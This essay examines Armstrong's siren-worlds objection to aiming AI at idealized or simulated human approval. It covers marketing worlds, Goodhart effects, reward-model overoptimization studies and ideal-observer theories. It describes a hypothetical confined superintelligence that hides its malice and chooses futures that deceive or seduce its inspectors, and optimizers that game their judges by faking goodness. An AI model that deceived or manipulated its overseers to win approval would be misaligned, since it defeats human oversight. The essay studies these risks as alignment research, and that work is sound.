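# Siren worlds as an objection to alignment targets built on idealized or simulated human approval

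## The siren worlds thought experiment and the proposals it challenges

A siren world is a possible future that looks irresistibly attractive to whoever inspects it but hides terrible features. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, introduced the idea in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong. He was objecting to proposals that a very powerful AI should aim for good outcomes, defined as whatever people would endorse if they had enough time, information and clarity of mind to judge well. Armstrong worries that a powerful search for such outcomes may find some that people would endorse but shouldn't.

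### Why anyone would aim an AI at approval

An AI needs an alignment target, which is what its designers want it to aim at, as distinct from the method they use to make it aim there. Nobody knows how to write that target down. Most people's first idea is a list of good things, but an AI that pursued such a list with great power would have no reason to preserve anything the list left out. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, cites the philosopher William Frankena's list as a warning. His list of things worth wanting for their own sake starts with life, consciousness and activity, goes on to health, pleasure and happiness, and is still incomplete after another 25 items.

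Giving people what they ask for is no better. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his request exactly but does not help him, because he wanted the diamond.

Designers also cannot just instruct the machine to do what is right. A commenter on an essay that the LessWrong contributor crazy88 co-wrote illustrates this with chess. Suppose a philosophy student advises a chess programmer to have the program make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed moves that nobody will later regret. The programmer cannot use this advice, because the program needs a test it can compute, such as whether a position counts as a win. With that test, it can search ahead and approximate the best move. Designers of a beneficial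 AI likewise need a definition of "good" that a machine can at least approximate.

One way to get such a definition is to rely on a judge. People may be unable to state their values, but they can often recognize a good thing when they see it, and they would presumably do so more reliably with more knowledge and more time to think. So the designers describe a process for finding out what is good and leave the AI to carry it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with direct specification and describes the typical case as an appeal to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. According to *Superintelligence 14*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, the strategy is attractive because it hands the hard intellectual work to the AI.

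Ideal advisor theories, the first of four relevant versions of the strategy, were developed in moral philosophy independently of AI. They hold that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to pursue. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critic of these theories, describes this as what "my fully informed self" would have me do.

Paul Christiano (2012) proposed simulated deliberation in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. In this proposal, a person simulated from a precise model of their brain thinks for a very long time in good conditions, and the result defines the AI's goal. The AI would not have to run the simulation, only reason about its result.

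Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's answer to Fred's problem for humanity as a whole. The AI would do what humanity would converge on wanting if people knew more, thought faster and had grown further together.

An approval-directed agent, also Christiano's idea, chooses one action at a time. It takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after long consideration.

A single formula covers most of this. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from his blog on AI control, Christiano supposes that his preferences amount to a function U that gives every possible world a number. He does not know a simple specification of U. So he defines U(w) as how good he would judge the world w to be after an idealized process of reflection, and he then treats actions in the same way, with U′(a) as how good he would judge the action a to be. Write J for the judge's score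 and x for whatever the judge is scoring. The instruction to the AI becomes:

choose the option x, out of all the options in a set X, for which J(x) is highest.

If the AI cannot compute J(x) exactly, it uses its best estimate. The proposals differ in who the judge is and in whether X contains entire futures or only the next action. Some fit the formula better than others. An ideal advisor theory is a claim about what "good" means, and it involves no search until somebody tells a machine to maximize good under that definition. CEV is based on agreement among many people, whereas the formula has a single score. But in each case a judge's verdict stands in for goodness, and a powerful optimizer may end up working to obtain that verdict.

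### An evil AI that may only make suggestions

Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that is evil, rather than badly programmed or indifferent, and has hidden this. Its makers have confined it to being something like an oracle, a system that only answers questions. They ask it to design future worlds and present each one for inspection, along with a plan for bringing it about. If the inspectors approve of a world, the plan goes ahead. Armstrong assumes that the plan works perfectly and that the constraints make the AI carry out all these steps honestly, leaving it free to choose only which worlds to show.

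With that freedom, the AI designs a siren world. The inspectors find it irresistible and approve it, and the world comes into existence with everything in it that they failed to see. The scenario favors the inspectors, since the AI has neither lied to them nor escaped its confinement, and the plan did what it was supposed to do. All the harm comes from how the world was selected.

Armstrong argues that the inspectors would miss the horror because what he calls the inspection criteria, even taken together, are far simpler than a universe. They include the judge's values and preferences, the ways the judge looks into a world and follows up on first impressions, the measures that reduce masses of data to something readable, and any devious schemes the judge may devise for finding out what is really going on. The AI therefore has a well-defined design problem, which is to pass the criteria and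 fill the remaining space, enormous in a large universe, with as much misery as possible.

The judge's score for a world w can depend only on v(w), everything the judge ends up perceiving of that world. There are vastly more possible worlds than possible impressions of them, so huge numbers of worlds must share an impression and receive the same score. This proves that the judge cannot tell certain worlds apart, but not that a hideous world lies behind one of the most appealing impressions. The thought experiment makes that further claim believable by introducing an evil superintelligence, which is far cleverer than the inspectors, has a universe to hide things in, and would probably manage to build such a world. Armstrong allows that the AI would fail if the criteria were perfect, and so already contained a good solution to the problem of saying what is valuable. But then the designers would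 already have their list of values and would not need a judge.

### Taking the AI away

Armstrong then drops the malicious AI from the argument. The AI was an intuition pump, meant to show that siren worlds can exist. If an AI could design such a world, then it is possible whether or not anyone sets out to build it. An unconstrained search through all possible worlds would eventually reach it, even if the searchers had the best intentions. If they stopped to inspect it, they would fall for it, because a siren world is by definition "irresistibly attractive."

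The danger now depends on whether the set of options contains such worlds, whether the search is thorough enough to reach them, and whether the judge's verdict decides the outcome. It no longer depends on malice, so the argument applies to the four proposals, none of which involves an evil AI.

Armstrong raises an objection to his own argument, that such a search may be unlikely to end on a siren world. A full search will also find eutopias, worlds that really are very good, and some of these will be highly seductive too. A siren world has to contain both its horrors and a vast apparatus for concealing them, and the apparatus adds complexity. It may be easier to be happy than to fake happiness while suffering. Eutopias might then outnumber siren worlds among the top scorers, and someone who picked at random from the top would probably be safe. Armstrong does not rebut this reasoning, but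 says that siren worlds are not the only danger.

### Marketing worlds

A marketing world is a possible world optimized to win the judge's approval. Nobody intends it to hide anything evil, but it may be terrible in every respect that doesn't affect its score. Armstrong compares it to an old worry about machines that maximize happiness, which is that wiring people's mouths into a smile demonstrates happiness more reliably than making them happy. People in a real eutopia don't keep announcing how happy they are in case a hypothetical observer is looking in, so a eutopia misses some of the points that a marketing world gets.

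He sharpens this with a contest between two superintelligences, each running a world. A human observer will score both worlds on some scale X that both superintelligences know. One has a population of independently happy people whom it does not aggressively compel. The other has human-looking puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything, and it controls them so well that no outside observer can tell. He asks which superintelligence is better placed to maximize its score.

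The puppeteer can score at least as high on X as the free people, and will usually score higher, whatever X measures. It can make its puppets do anything the free people might do in front of the observer, and it can also stage performances that free people would never give, so it has a larger set of performances to choose from. This result depends on Armstrong's stipulation that the observer cannot detect the control. An observer who could reliably perceive whether the people were free would reverse the result, so the argument depends on whether a judge can have that kind of access.

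Armstrong presents this as an epistemic version of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a school's exam results are evidence of how well it teaches until it starts teaching to the exam. The inspection criteria, which are the measure here, may track goodness quite well across the worlds a person would ordinarily think of, but they fail to track it among worlds selected for passing them.

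One commenter under the post suggested the term overfitting, which in machine learning describes a model that matches its training data exactly but misses the pattern behind them. The reply was that the two problems are closely similar but not the same. An overfitted model has fitted noise, whereas a search that ends on a marketing world has fitted approval instead of goodness. More data is a standard cure for overfitting, but more data about what the judge approves of would only help the search fit approval more closely.

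Another commenter doubted that marketing worlds are plausible, arguing that the things people value occur together. A request for a society with few abortions would probably also produce less poverty, less sexism and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Similarly, a request for a fast and efficient car would not produce one shaped like a brick, even if it didn't mention aerodynamics. On this view, a world that scored very well on everything people thought to specify and very badly on the rest would take extra work to build.

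The reply in the thread was that the world with the very highest A need not be high in B, even though some worlds are high in both. For example, the lowest possible abortion rate belongs to a world without conception, or without people. A marketing world is optimized only to persuade the judge, so it loses real liberty wherever that loss would improve the appearance of liberty. The objector answered that one could specify liberty too, and was challenged to define it in code.

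The bundling objection has some force for qualities that a search measures directly. Aerodynamics comes along with speed because a track test measures the car's actual speed. A judge inspecting a world, however, scores how free or happy its inhabitants look. For the objection to succeed there, producing happy people would have to be easier than producing a convincing show of them, even for a designer with complete control over the show. That may be true of some goods and some judges, but nobody in the exchange showed that it holds in general.

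Armstrong argues that inspecting worlds more carefully does not change the structure of the problem. If the searchers rely on a summary statistic, the search will find whatever best satisfies it. If they use the statistic as a first filter, followed by a deeper automated check and a brief look by a person, the search will find worlds that pass the filter and the check and seduce the person. Inspection criteria, by definition, include every test the judge applies, so a new test becomes part of the criteria and cannot serve as an independent safeguard. Different criteria give different rankings, but in his view marketing worlds, and possibly siren worlds, come out on top of each. Checks are still useful, because a test that detects real suffering rules out some bad worlds and better criteria leave less room for cheating. His claim concerns the very top of the ranking under an unlimited search,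 and he recommends limiting the search.

### Concealment and seduction

A bad world can win approval in two ways. In concealment, the judge approves because a fact that would change the verdict is hidden or buried in more complexity than the judge can take in. In seduction, the world's presentation changes the judge's verdict or values by a means the judge would have rejected beforehand. The crudest seduction would be a direct hack of the human mind, perhaps by a series of coloured flashes, and Armstrong supposes that the AI would use such hacks if they existed.

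He thinks he would fall for something subtler, a world that at first looks complicated, wrong and a little frightening, but hints at something more. As the viewer explores it, they see patterns and begin to better understand both the world and the meaning of good. The world confirms ideas about a worthwhile life that they had only half formed, and some they did not know they had. It prompts them to try thought experiments, then supports the insights they draw from them. Each doubt becomes further evidence of how well the AI understands their values. The viewer could keep looking for years and feel wiser all the time, while the AI has hidden the suffering at a level of complexity no human mind will reach.

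That passage involves both concealment and seduction, which call for opposite treatment. More information and a longer look are the natural remedy for concealment, but they may make seduction worse because they prolong the exposure. A later comment under the post describes a starker case. An inspector looks at a predicted image of a random spot on Earth and sees a billboard, put there by a future AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The billboard gives a persuasive argument for building that AI, with instructions. The inspector follows them, so the decision that the inspection was supposed to inform no longer matters.

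Seduction is also hard to distinguish from really learning what matters. In both cases, much as Armstrong's viewer does, a person would find half-formed ideas becoming clear and doubts giving way to reasons. Any proposal that relies on reflection is meant to let judges change their minds in this way. The clause about routes the judge would have disowned beforehand tries to separate the two cases, but only roughly, because people sometimes come to endorse, with good reason, an influence they would once have refused.

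### The proposal Armstrong had in view

Armstrong uses the search in Christiano's indirect normativity as his example of an unconstrained search through possible worlds, and he credits it with inspiring the siren world concept. Christiano called the scheme an inadequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. Siren worlds challenge that modest claim because they suggest how the scheme could lead to terrible consequences that are not obvious.

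A commenter asked how anyone would conduct such a search, since no computer can simulate whole universes and a siren world that nobody can observe can't mislead anyone. The reply gave two reasons to care. First, Christiano's write-up has the problem as it stands. Second, people may well ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its own choice, then glance at the result and say yes or no, which is the original oracle story on a smaller scale. The commenter objected that if the AI is trustworthy, one could ask it to explain what is good, and if it is not, one should not have it exploring futures at all. The reply to this accepted the second point as another argument against using an AI that is merely confined.

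Another early commenter said they had never regarded what a human would think of a world, seen through some "defined window process", as a viable form of indirect normativity or an alternative to CEV, because of the siren problem. On that view, the argument counts against relying on people to judge finished worlds, but not against CEV. Whether CEV avoids the problem depends on how the extrapolation works, particularly on whether the people in it also judge by looking at what an optimizer has chosen to show them.

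## Why a strong search finds outcomes that fool the judge

The thought experiment describes a terrible world that wins approval. It counts against a real proposal only if a search for approval would tend to select such a world, and showing that takes four premises. As before, J is the judge's score for an outcome and V is the outcome's true value.

1. J differs from V for at least some outcomes.
2. Some outcomes with low V score close to the highest J available.
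3. The search can reach those outcomes.
4. Choosing by J favors them over outcomes with high V.

Most critics in the discussion under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* accepted that a search could find bad worlds but disputed that it would select them over good ones.

### How wrong the judge has to be

Most people would accept that an ordinary person can misjudge an entire future. It is less clear that an ideal judge with full information can err, because on some theories that judge's approval is what makes an outcome good. For any judge who can err, J = V + E, where J is the judge's score for an outcome, V is its true value, and E is the judge's error.

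Small errors do little harm. Suppose that E never exceeds 10 points in either direction and that the best available world is worth 100. That world scores at least 90, so a world worth less than 80, which scores less than 90, cannot win. In general, if the errors never exceed e, the top-scoring world is worth at most 2e less than the best one, however hard anyone searches, so a siren world can win only if the judge is very wrong about it.

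The argument therefore needs E to be huge for at least one world. One commenter took Armstrong to be claiming that worlds meeting people's stated criteria but failing their unstated ones outnumber the worlds that meet both. The reply was that this misstated the claim. Siren and marketing worlds are rare, and the claim was only that the worlds that do best on the stated criteria are unlikely to satisfy the unstated ones. So a judge's record on ordinary cases is poor evidence of safety. Someone could judge a million randomly chosen worlds correctly and still be wrong by 150 points about the one world the search selects.

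Armstrong's puppet example makes it believable that a human inspector could make an error that large. The inspector perceives very little of a world, and its designer may completely control that part.

### Finding a world by designing it

One commenter pointed out that an unconstrained search would find neither a siren world nor even a very good one, because there are too many possible worlds to consider. The commenter still saw a danger in a capable AI, which would work out what its judge would rate highest and design that, much as an engineer designs a bridge without listing every possible arrangement of steel. The commenter expected such an AI to spend far too much effort on making the world look good, and perhaps to leave dark things in it because they were needed for that appearance.

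How far the design can exploit the judge depends on how the AI's abilities compare with the judge's. A commenter, evidently Christiano since he calls the scheme behind Armstrong's post "my original proposal", asked why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. The reply was that a powerful search takes only a powerful AI, whereas an excellent evaluation would amount to solving the problem of specifying values. That is a fair answer when the judge is a person looking at a screen. The rejoinder was that neither the search nor the evaluation requires an AI if a hypothetical process defines "good", and in that case the judge may be stipulated to be as capable as we like.

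Some futures might also contain deceivers. Another commenter observed that a future run by an AI with slightly wrong goals could look just like a siren world. Since designers are more likely to get an AI's goals wrong than exactly right, such futures would be "rather too common" among the options.

### Why a high score might still be good news

Even if terrible worlds with high scores exist and the search can reach them, it might still prefer good ones. One commenter imagined two functions over the possible worlds, one for how much people would truly prefer each world and one for a stand-in that people can actually define. Raising the required score on the stand-in at first improves the worlds that pass. Beyond some point it excludes the truly best world, because the two functions peak in different places. It seems to follow, as Armstrong says, that asking for too much is dangerous.

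The commenter denied that this follows, arguing that the world that scores highest on the stand-in need not have low true value, even if a different world has the highest true value. People designed the stand-in to track value, so its top-scoring world should still be their best bet, and a random world with a lower score should be worth less on average.

The reply must be Armstrong's, because its writer mentions having added arguments to the post. He conceded the point and relied instead on separate reasons for expecting marketing worlds to be bad, chiefly that effort used for one thing is no longer available for another. For example, if people want apples and the search counts bananas, the world with the most bananas probably contains no apples.

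Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter offered a simple model in which Armstrong's premises hold but his conclusion fails. Suppose that J and V are unrelated among acceptable worlds. The acceptable world with the highest J is then a random draw with respect to V, so on average it is no worse than the acceptable world Armstrong would pick at random. The commenter added that a "random" world may have a hidden advantage, because if worlds are drawn according to how likely they are to come about, the draw already favors worlds that people would work to create.

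Elementary statistics supports these critics when the judge's errors are well behaved. Let V and E be independent and normally distributed (the bell curve), each with mean 0 and the same variance, and suppose that an outcome scores 4. V and E play identical parts in the sum, so on average each accounts for half of it, and the outcome's expected value is 2. The general formula is:

expected V, given a score of j = j × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

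If the values and errors have equal variances, an outcome's expected value is half its score. If the errors had nine times the variance of the values, it would be one tenth, so an outcome that scored 4 would have an expected value of 0.4. The highest-scoring outcome is therefore usually worse than its score, and the expected gap grows with the score. But expected value also rises with the score, so choosing the highest-scoring outcome is still the best policy for someone who knows nothing else. Very bad outcomes are also rare among those with high scores. If both variances are 1, an outcome that scores 4 has only about a 1 in 430 chance of being worse than average.

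### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if enormous errors are more common than the bell curve implies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are heavy-tailed in this sense. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one of them is probably extreme and the other ordinary.

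Kwa and colleagues suppose that someone keeps only the outcomes whose score J is above a threshold, and then raises the threshold without limit. They assume that V and E are independent, that V has a finite average, and that E has a heavy tail while V has a sufficiently lighter one. They prove that the expected V of the surviving outcomes then approaches the average V of all outcomes, which is what choosing at random would give.

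For example, suppose V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the chance that the error exceeds a large number x falls as 1/x³. To pass a threshold of 10, an outcome with V = 2 needs an error above 8, and an outcome with V = −2 needs an error above 12. The better outcome is therefore (12/8)³, or about 3.4, times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100 the ratio is (102/98)³, or about 1.13, and at 1,000 it is 1.01. The 4-point difference in V hardly matters once nearly the whole score has to come from error. The expected V of the outcomes that pass is about 0.3 at a threshold of 10, 0.03 at 100 and 0.003 at 1,000. If the error were normal with variance 1, the expected V would be about 5 at a threshold of 10 and would keep rising with the threshold.

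Kwa and colleagues prove that this last pattern is general. If the errors are independent of V, their tail is thin enough, and V has no upper limit, then expected V rises without limit as the threshold rises. Whether hard selection on J is very useful or useless can therefore depend on how often the judge makes mistakes larger than any yet seen.

Even the heavy-tailed result only partly supports Armstrong's argument, because the search ends up with an average option, not a terrible one. How bad an average option is depends on the set being searched. The average policy a parliament might consider is probably tolerable, but the average physically possible arrangement of a galaxy is presumably lifeless.

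The theorems about thresholds also assume that the judge's errors are independent of how good the outcome is. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors break this assumption, and they give an example in which thin tails offer no protection. V is again normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge is exactly right about every outcome with a value below −1 or above 1. For values in between, its errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Outcomes with very high V are so rare that nearly everything above a high threshold is a mediocre outcome with a large error in its favor. As the threshold rises, expected V levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the mediocre outcomes nearest to 1 need the least help from error.) A strong enough search can therefore select mediocre outcomes even when the judge is unbiased at every level of value and exactly right about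 the best and worst outcomes.

### When looking good competes with being good

A search does worse than average only if it gives up V to gain J. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when a machine would do this. In the paper's model, a state of the world is a list of attributes that people value. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and resources are limited. The machine's goal is a proxy that rises with some attributes and leaves out the rest.

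"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute, spend the freed resources on one the proxy counts, and score higher, so it would not have settled. In one example, the paper optimizes each possible pair of attributes in turn, and true utility eventually turns negative every time. The paper also notes that the process may never settle, and that settling alone does not make the final state bad. A second theorem gives the conditions under which overoptimization is certain.

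*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links this problem to principal–agent models in economics, in which someone designs incentives for an agent whose actions they can only partly observe. An employee whose pay depends on the measurable part of a job has a reason to neglect the rest. A judge who inspects worlds creates the same incentive to neglect whatever doesn't affect the judge's impression.

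Many good features of a world leave some trace that the judge can see, so a designer can win approval either by improving the world or by improving how it looks. A commenter argued that as a world approaches perfection, real goodness becomes harder to add while exploiting a human bias stays about as difficult as before, so tricks eventually become the easier way to win approval.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer divides effort between improving a world and making it look better to the judge. Putting a units into improvement produces true value V = 2√a, and putting b units into appearance adds b/10 to the judge's error. The judge's score is V plus the error. To maximize the score, the designer puts the first 100 units into improvement and the rest into appearance, which raises the score more per unit after that point. With 100 units in total, V is 20, the highest possible for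 that amount of effort. With 10,000 units, V is still 20, though it could have been 200, and the score is 1,010, of which 990 is error.

In this example, extra power does not make the world worse, but nearly all of it is wasted on appearances. The commenter also allowed that the best-looking world might be very good. That world would be terrible if creating the appearance destroyed something valuable, as when a designer controls people to make them look free. It would also be terrible if faking improvement took less effort than real improvement from the start, because the designer would then improve nothing.

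Another commenter in the thread described a marketing world that might be quite pleasant. Its inhabitants know that their existence depends on appealing to an inspector, so they cover the surface of their society with flashing lights and do as they like in the layers too deep for the inspector to notice. The commenter expected looking good to correlate with being good even in extreme cases. The reply was that a designer who won't sacrifice the inhabitants' happiness is still at a disadvantage against one who will make them behave however the score requires.

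#### Values as a package

The critic who compared human values to the features of a fast car, which come as a package, denied that there is much competition of this kind. The critic accused Armstrong's side of treating every aspect of society as an independent slider that an AI can set at will. But a future society would consist of human beings who would have to cooperate to build it over time, and physics and human nature limit the possible combinations.

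If that is right, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof fails, because it assumes that lowering an omitted attribute frees resources. Making a car less aerodynamic doesn't free resources, since the car then needs more power to go at the same speed.

One reply was that a car does not need to be aerodynamic if you first remove the air. The argument's weak point is that features occur together only under particular conditions, which a strong optimizer may be able to change. Education, wealth and happiness may well go together in a society of people who run their own lives, but a designer who controls the inhabitants like puppets can make all three appear to be present when none of them is.

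The critic thought that only an all-powerful genie could do such things, and that no AI would be one. The reply was that an AI might be an all-powerful genie compared with humans, which is enough for the argument. The disagreement is partly about how strong the search is. For modest changes to existing societies, the package view is plausible and Armstrong's examples look contrived. The package view is much less convincing when the designer controls everything the judge will see.

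#### The cost of faking

Armstrong had raised the possibility that being happy is easier than faking it. A commenter restated this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A siren has to understand people's values and also aim to seduce them. An agent that cares about what people value will care about the people too, without any extra instructions. The friendly agent may therefore have the shorter description, and friendly worlds may be more common.

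The reply was that complexity is irrelevant, since siren worlds are indeed rare and are a threat only because they score so high. That is correct for a search that takes the very top of the ranking, because the number of good worlds further down doesn't affect what it selects.

The resources needed for faking also count against siren worlds in particular. Hidden torture uses up resources and adds nothing to the score. With limited resources, a search would find a higher-scoring world by keeping the attractive surface and having the torturers improve it instead. Without an evil designer, then, horrors would remain in the top-ranked worlds only if they helped produce that surface or used no resources. The argument therefore supports marketing worlds much better than siren worlds, because selecting for approval favors neglecting what the judge cannot see but not filling it with misery.

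### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once people select for it. Each appears in the argument.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high J also tends to choose a high error | The outcome that scores 4 and is worth 2 |
| Extremal | J tracks V among ordinary outcomes but not among extreme ones | The car that needs no aerodynamics in a vacuum |
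| Causal | J and V usually go together, but acting on J directly does nothing for V | Wiring people's mouths into a smile |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals takes advantage of the fact that J decides | The evil AI that designs a siren world |

A later commenter under Armstrong's post classed the evil AI as adversarial, and siren and marketing worlds without a builder as regressional, extremal or both. Extremal is the better label for marketing worlds, because Armstrong's conclusion holds only if the connection between approval and value weakens or reverses among the outcomes that a strong search selects. If the effect is regressional and the errors are well behaved, the highest-scoring outcome is still the best bet, as Armstrong's critics said. A marketing world is also partly causal, because its designer acts directly on the signs of a good life.

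### Experiments with learned judges

Nobody can run this search over possible worlds, but there are smaller versions of it. In *damiensnyder's shortform*, damiensnyder at first doubted the siren argument, thinking that a good world was more likely to seem optimal than a bad one. The post then quotes a comment that proposes finding the image that most strongly triggers a machine-learning classifier for cats and checking whether it looks like a cat. An unrestricted search for such an image often produces static or repeating texture that no person would call a cat. However, an image classifier is a much cruder judge than a person, so the analogy gives only weak evidence about human judges.

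Chatbot training is a closer parallel because it uses a learned model of human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to score highly with the reward model, which is the judge in this case, and its score is J. To find out when J and V diverge, researchers also need to know V, and asking people about every answer would be slow and expensive.

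Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by using one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of humans. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels, then optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. For best-of-n sampling, they drew n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. For reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to produce answers with higher proxy scores.

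They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized system and the original one. If P(x) is the probability that the optimized system gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the original gives it, then the KL divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all answers. It is zero when nothing has changed. Writing d for its square root and R for the gain in gold score, they fitted these curves:

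- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and vary smoothly with its size. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, even though the optimization is still pushing the proxy's score up. The curve for best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α/2β and, if extended, returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the curve for reinforcement learning returns at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The rise and fall correspond to the two regimes in the commenter's landscape of worlds, where a stand-in is a good guide at first and a bad one later. The experiment establishes this for a proxy and the model that trained it. It does not show that the outputs the gold model scored highest were good, since that model was also a learned approximation of human approval.

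Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing the system for moving too far from where it started, as measured by KL divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score the system could reach but did not measurably improve the gold score.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons. Its curves use GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, and the formula for reinforcement learning fits them with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. This is what we would expect from Armstrong's argument, since the optimizer can still exploit other flaws after one known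 flaw is corrected.

Kwa and colleagues investigated why the gold score falls by examining the tails of the scores from two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot with the larger one. Most of the results looked like a bell curve, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score. A chatbot that gave the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its responses would have moved far from its original behavior, by 13.35 units of KL divergence, but gained less than 0.03 in expected reward.

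So the errors in these models are probably light-tailed. But light-tailed errors that are independent of value should not make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors and the value are probably connected, perhaps because answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes also have features that people dislike. Alternatively, they suggest, a stronger search might find heavy tails, since they could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, or the reward models in the 2022 experiment may have had heavier tails than theirs.

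If a reward model did have heavy-tailed errors, keeping the KL divergence small would be no protection. A chatbot could behave normally almost all the time but, with probability about c/t, give an answer that scores above some huge number t. This would raise its expected score by at least about c, while its KL divergence from the original chatbot would shrink toward zero as t grows.

The most recent of these results concerns the effect of giving the judge more data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly in proportion to

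√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data and K is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use. The experiments follow the 2022 design with newer models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters supplies the comparisons, and the proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. The formula accounts for 97 to 99% of the variation, and it holds up across model sizes, levels of noise and methods of optimization.

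For a fixed amount of data, the formula implies that harder optimization improves performance until K is about as large as log M, after which performance levels off. A plateau is a milder failure than a decline, though the paper allows that performance can also degrade. The logarithm is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the judge with more data. Doubling the amount of useful optimization requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Doubling the best achievable performance requires raising the original number to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion.

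All of these experiments score single answers, and the results might differ for entire futures. A commenter in the 2014 thread suggested a direct test that could be run once an AI can propose futures for people to choose from. Testers would give the AI only half of the constraints that people care about and count how often its proposals happen to satisfy the other half. A high count would support the view that futures satisfying some human values tend to satisfy the rest, at least when an AI of that strength proposes them. A stronger AI might still find futures that satisfy the first half and violate the second.

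## Ideal advisors: whether approval defines what is good or only indicates it

A human inspector may approve of a terrible world because the inspector doesn't know enough about it. Philosophers have described judges without such gaps in their knowledge, and some philosophers hold that an outcome is good because such a judge would approve of it. If they are right, the judge's error is zero for every possible world, and the first premise of the argument from siren worlds is false.

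### Accounts of an ideal judge

Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, states a schema for theories of moral value that also fits accounts of what is good for a person:

x is valuable if and only if, and because, x elicits response R from judge S.

Each account fills in the judge and the response differently.

In Roderick Firth's account of morality, from the early 1950s, calling an act right means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the facts and can picture them all at once, as vividly as if they were in front of him. He is consistent, has no stake in who benefits and no passions about particular people, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth considered giving him love and compassion but decided against it. In the passage that Campbell quotes, Firth says that these virtues seem to be valuable to a judge because of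 the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, and the observer already has both.

Most of the other accounts idealize a particular person. They grew out of the simple view that whatever people desire is good for them. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives the easy counterexample of someone who desires a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects.

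Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, reports that Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean rational to desire. For Brandt, a thing is rational to desire if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy," in which they repeatedly and vividly picture all the information that could affect that desire. The information comes from the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Brandt called this value-free reflection because it uses no judgments about what is worth wanting.

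Improving a person may give them desires that have little to do with the original person's good. Shemmer imagines an uneducated laborer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self wants to work on a hard mathematical problem, but the laborer wouldn't necessarily be better off doing so. Peter Railton addresses this by separating the advisor from the person advised. In the definition that Loeb (1995) quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want or pursue if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and without errors in thinking or in choosing means to his ends. The informed self may love theorems and still want the laborer to want something else. Railton then bases his account of moral rightness on this definition.

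David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, and conditions to be ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Someone choosing between two careers, for example, would have to imagine thoroughly what each would be like, as well as know the facts about it. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), gave a similar account of reasons for action. He held that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances, and that such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would converge on what to want done in the same circumstances. Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea collectively.

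### If approval defines the good

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, defines idealizing subjectivism as the view that a thing is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes toward it after some idealization procedure. The words "and because" mean that the idealized person's approval makes the thing valuable. Without them, even someone who thinks that value exists independently of anybody's attitudes could accept the definition, on the grounds that a fully informed judge would be bound to recognize value.

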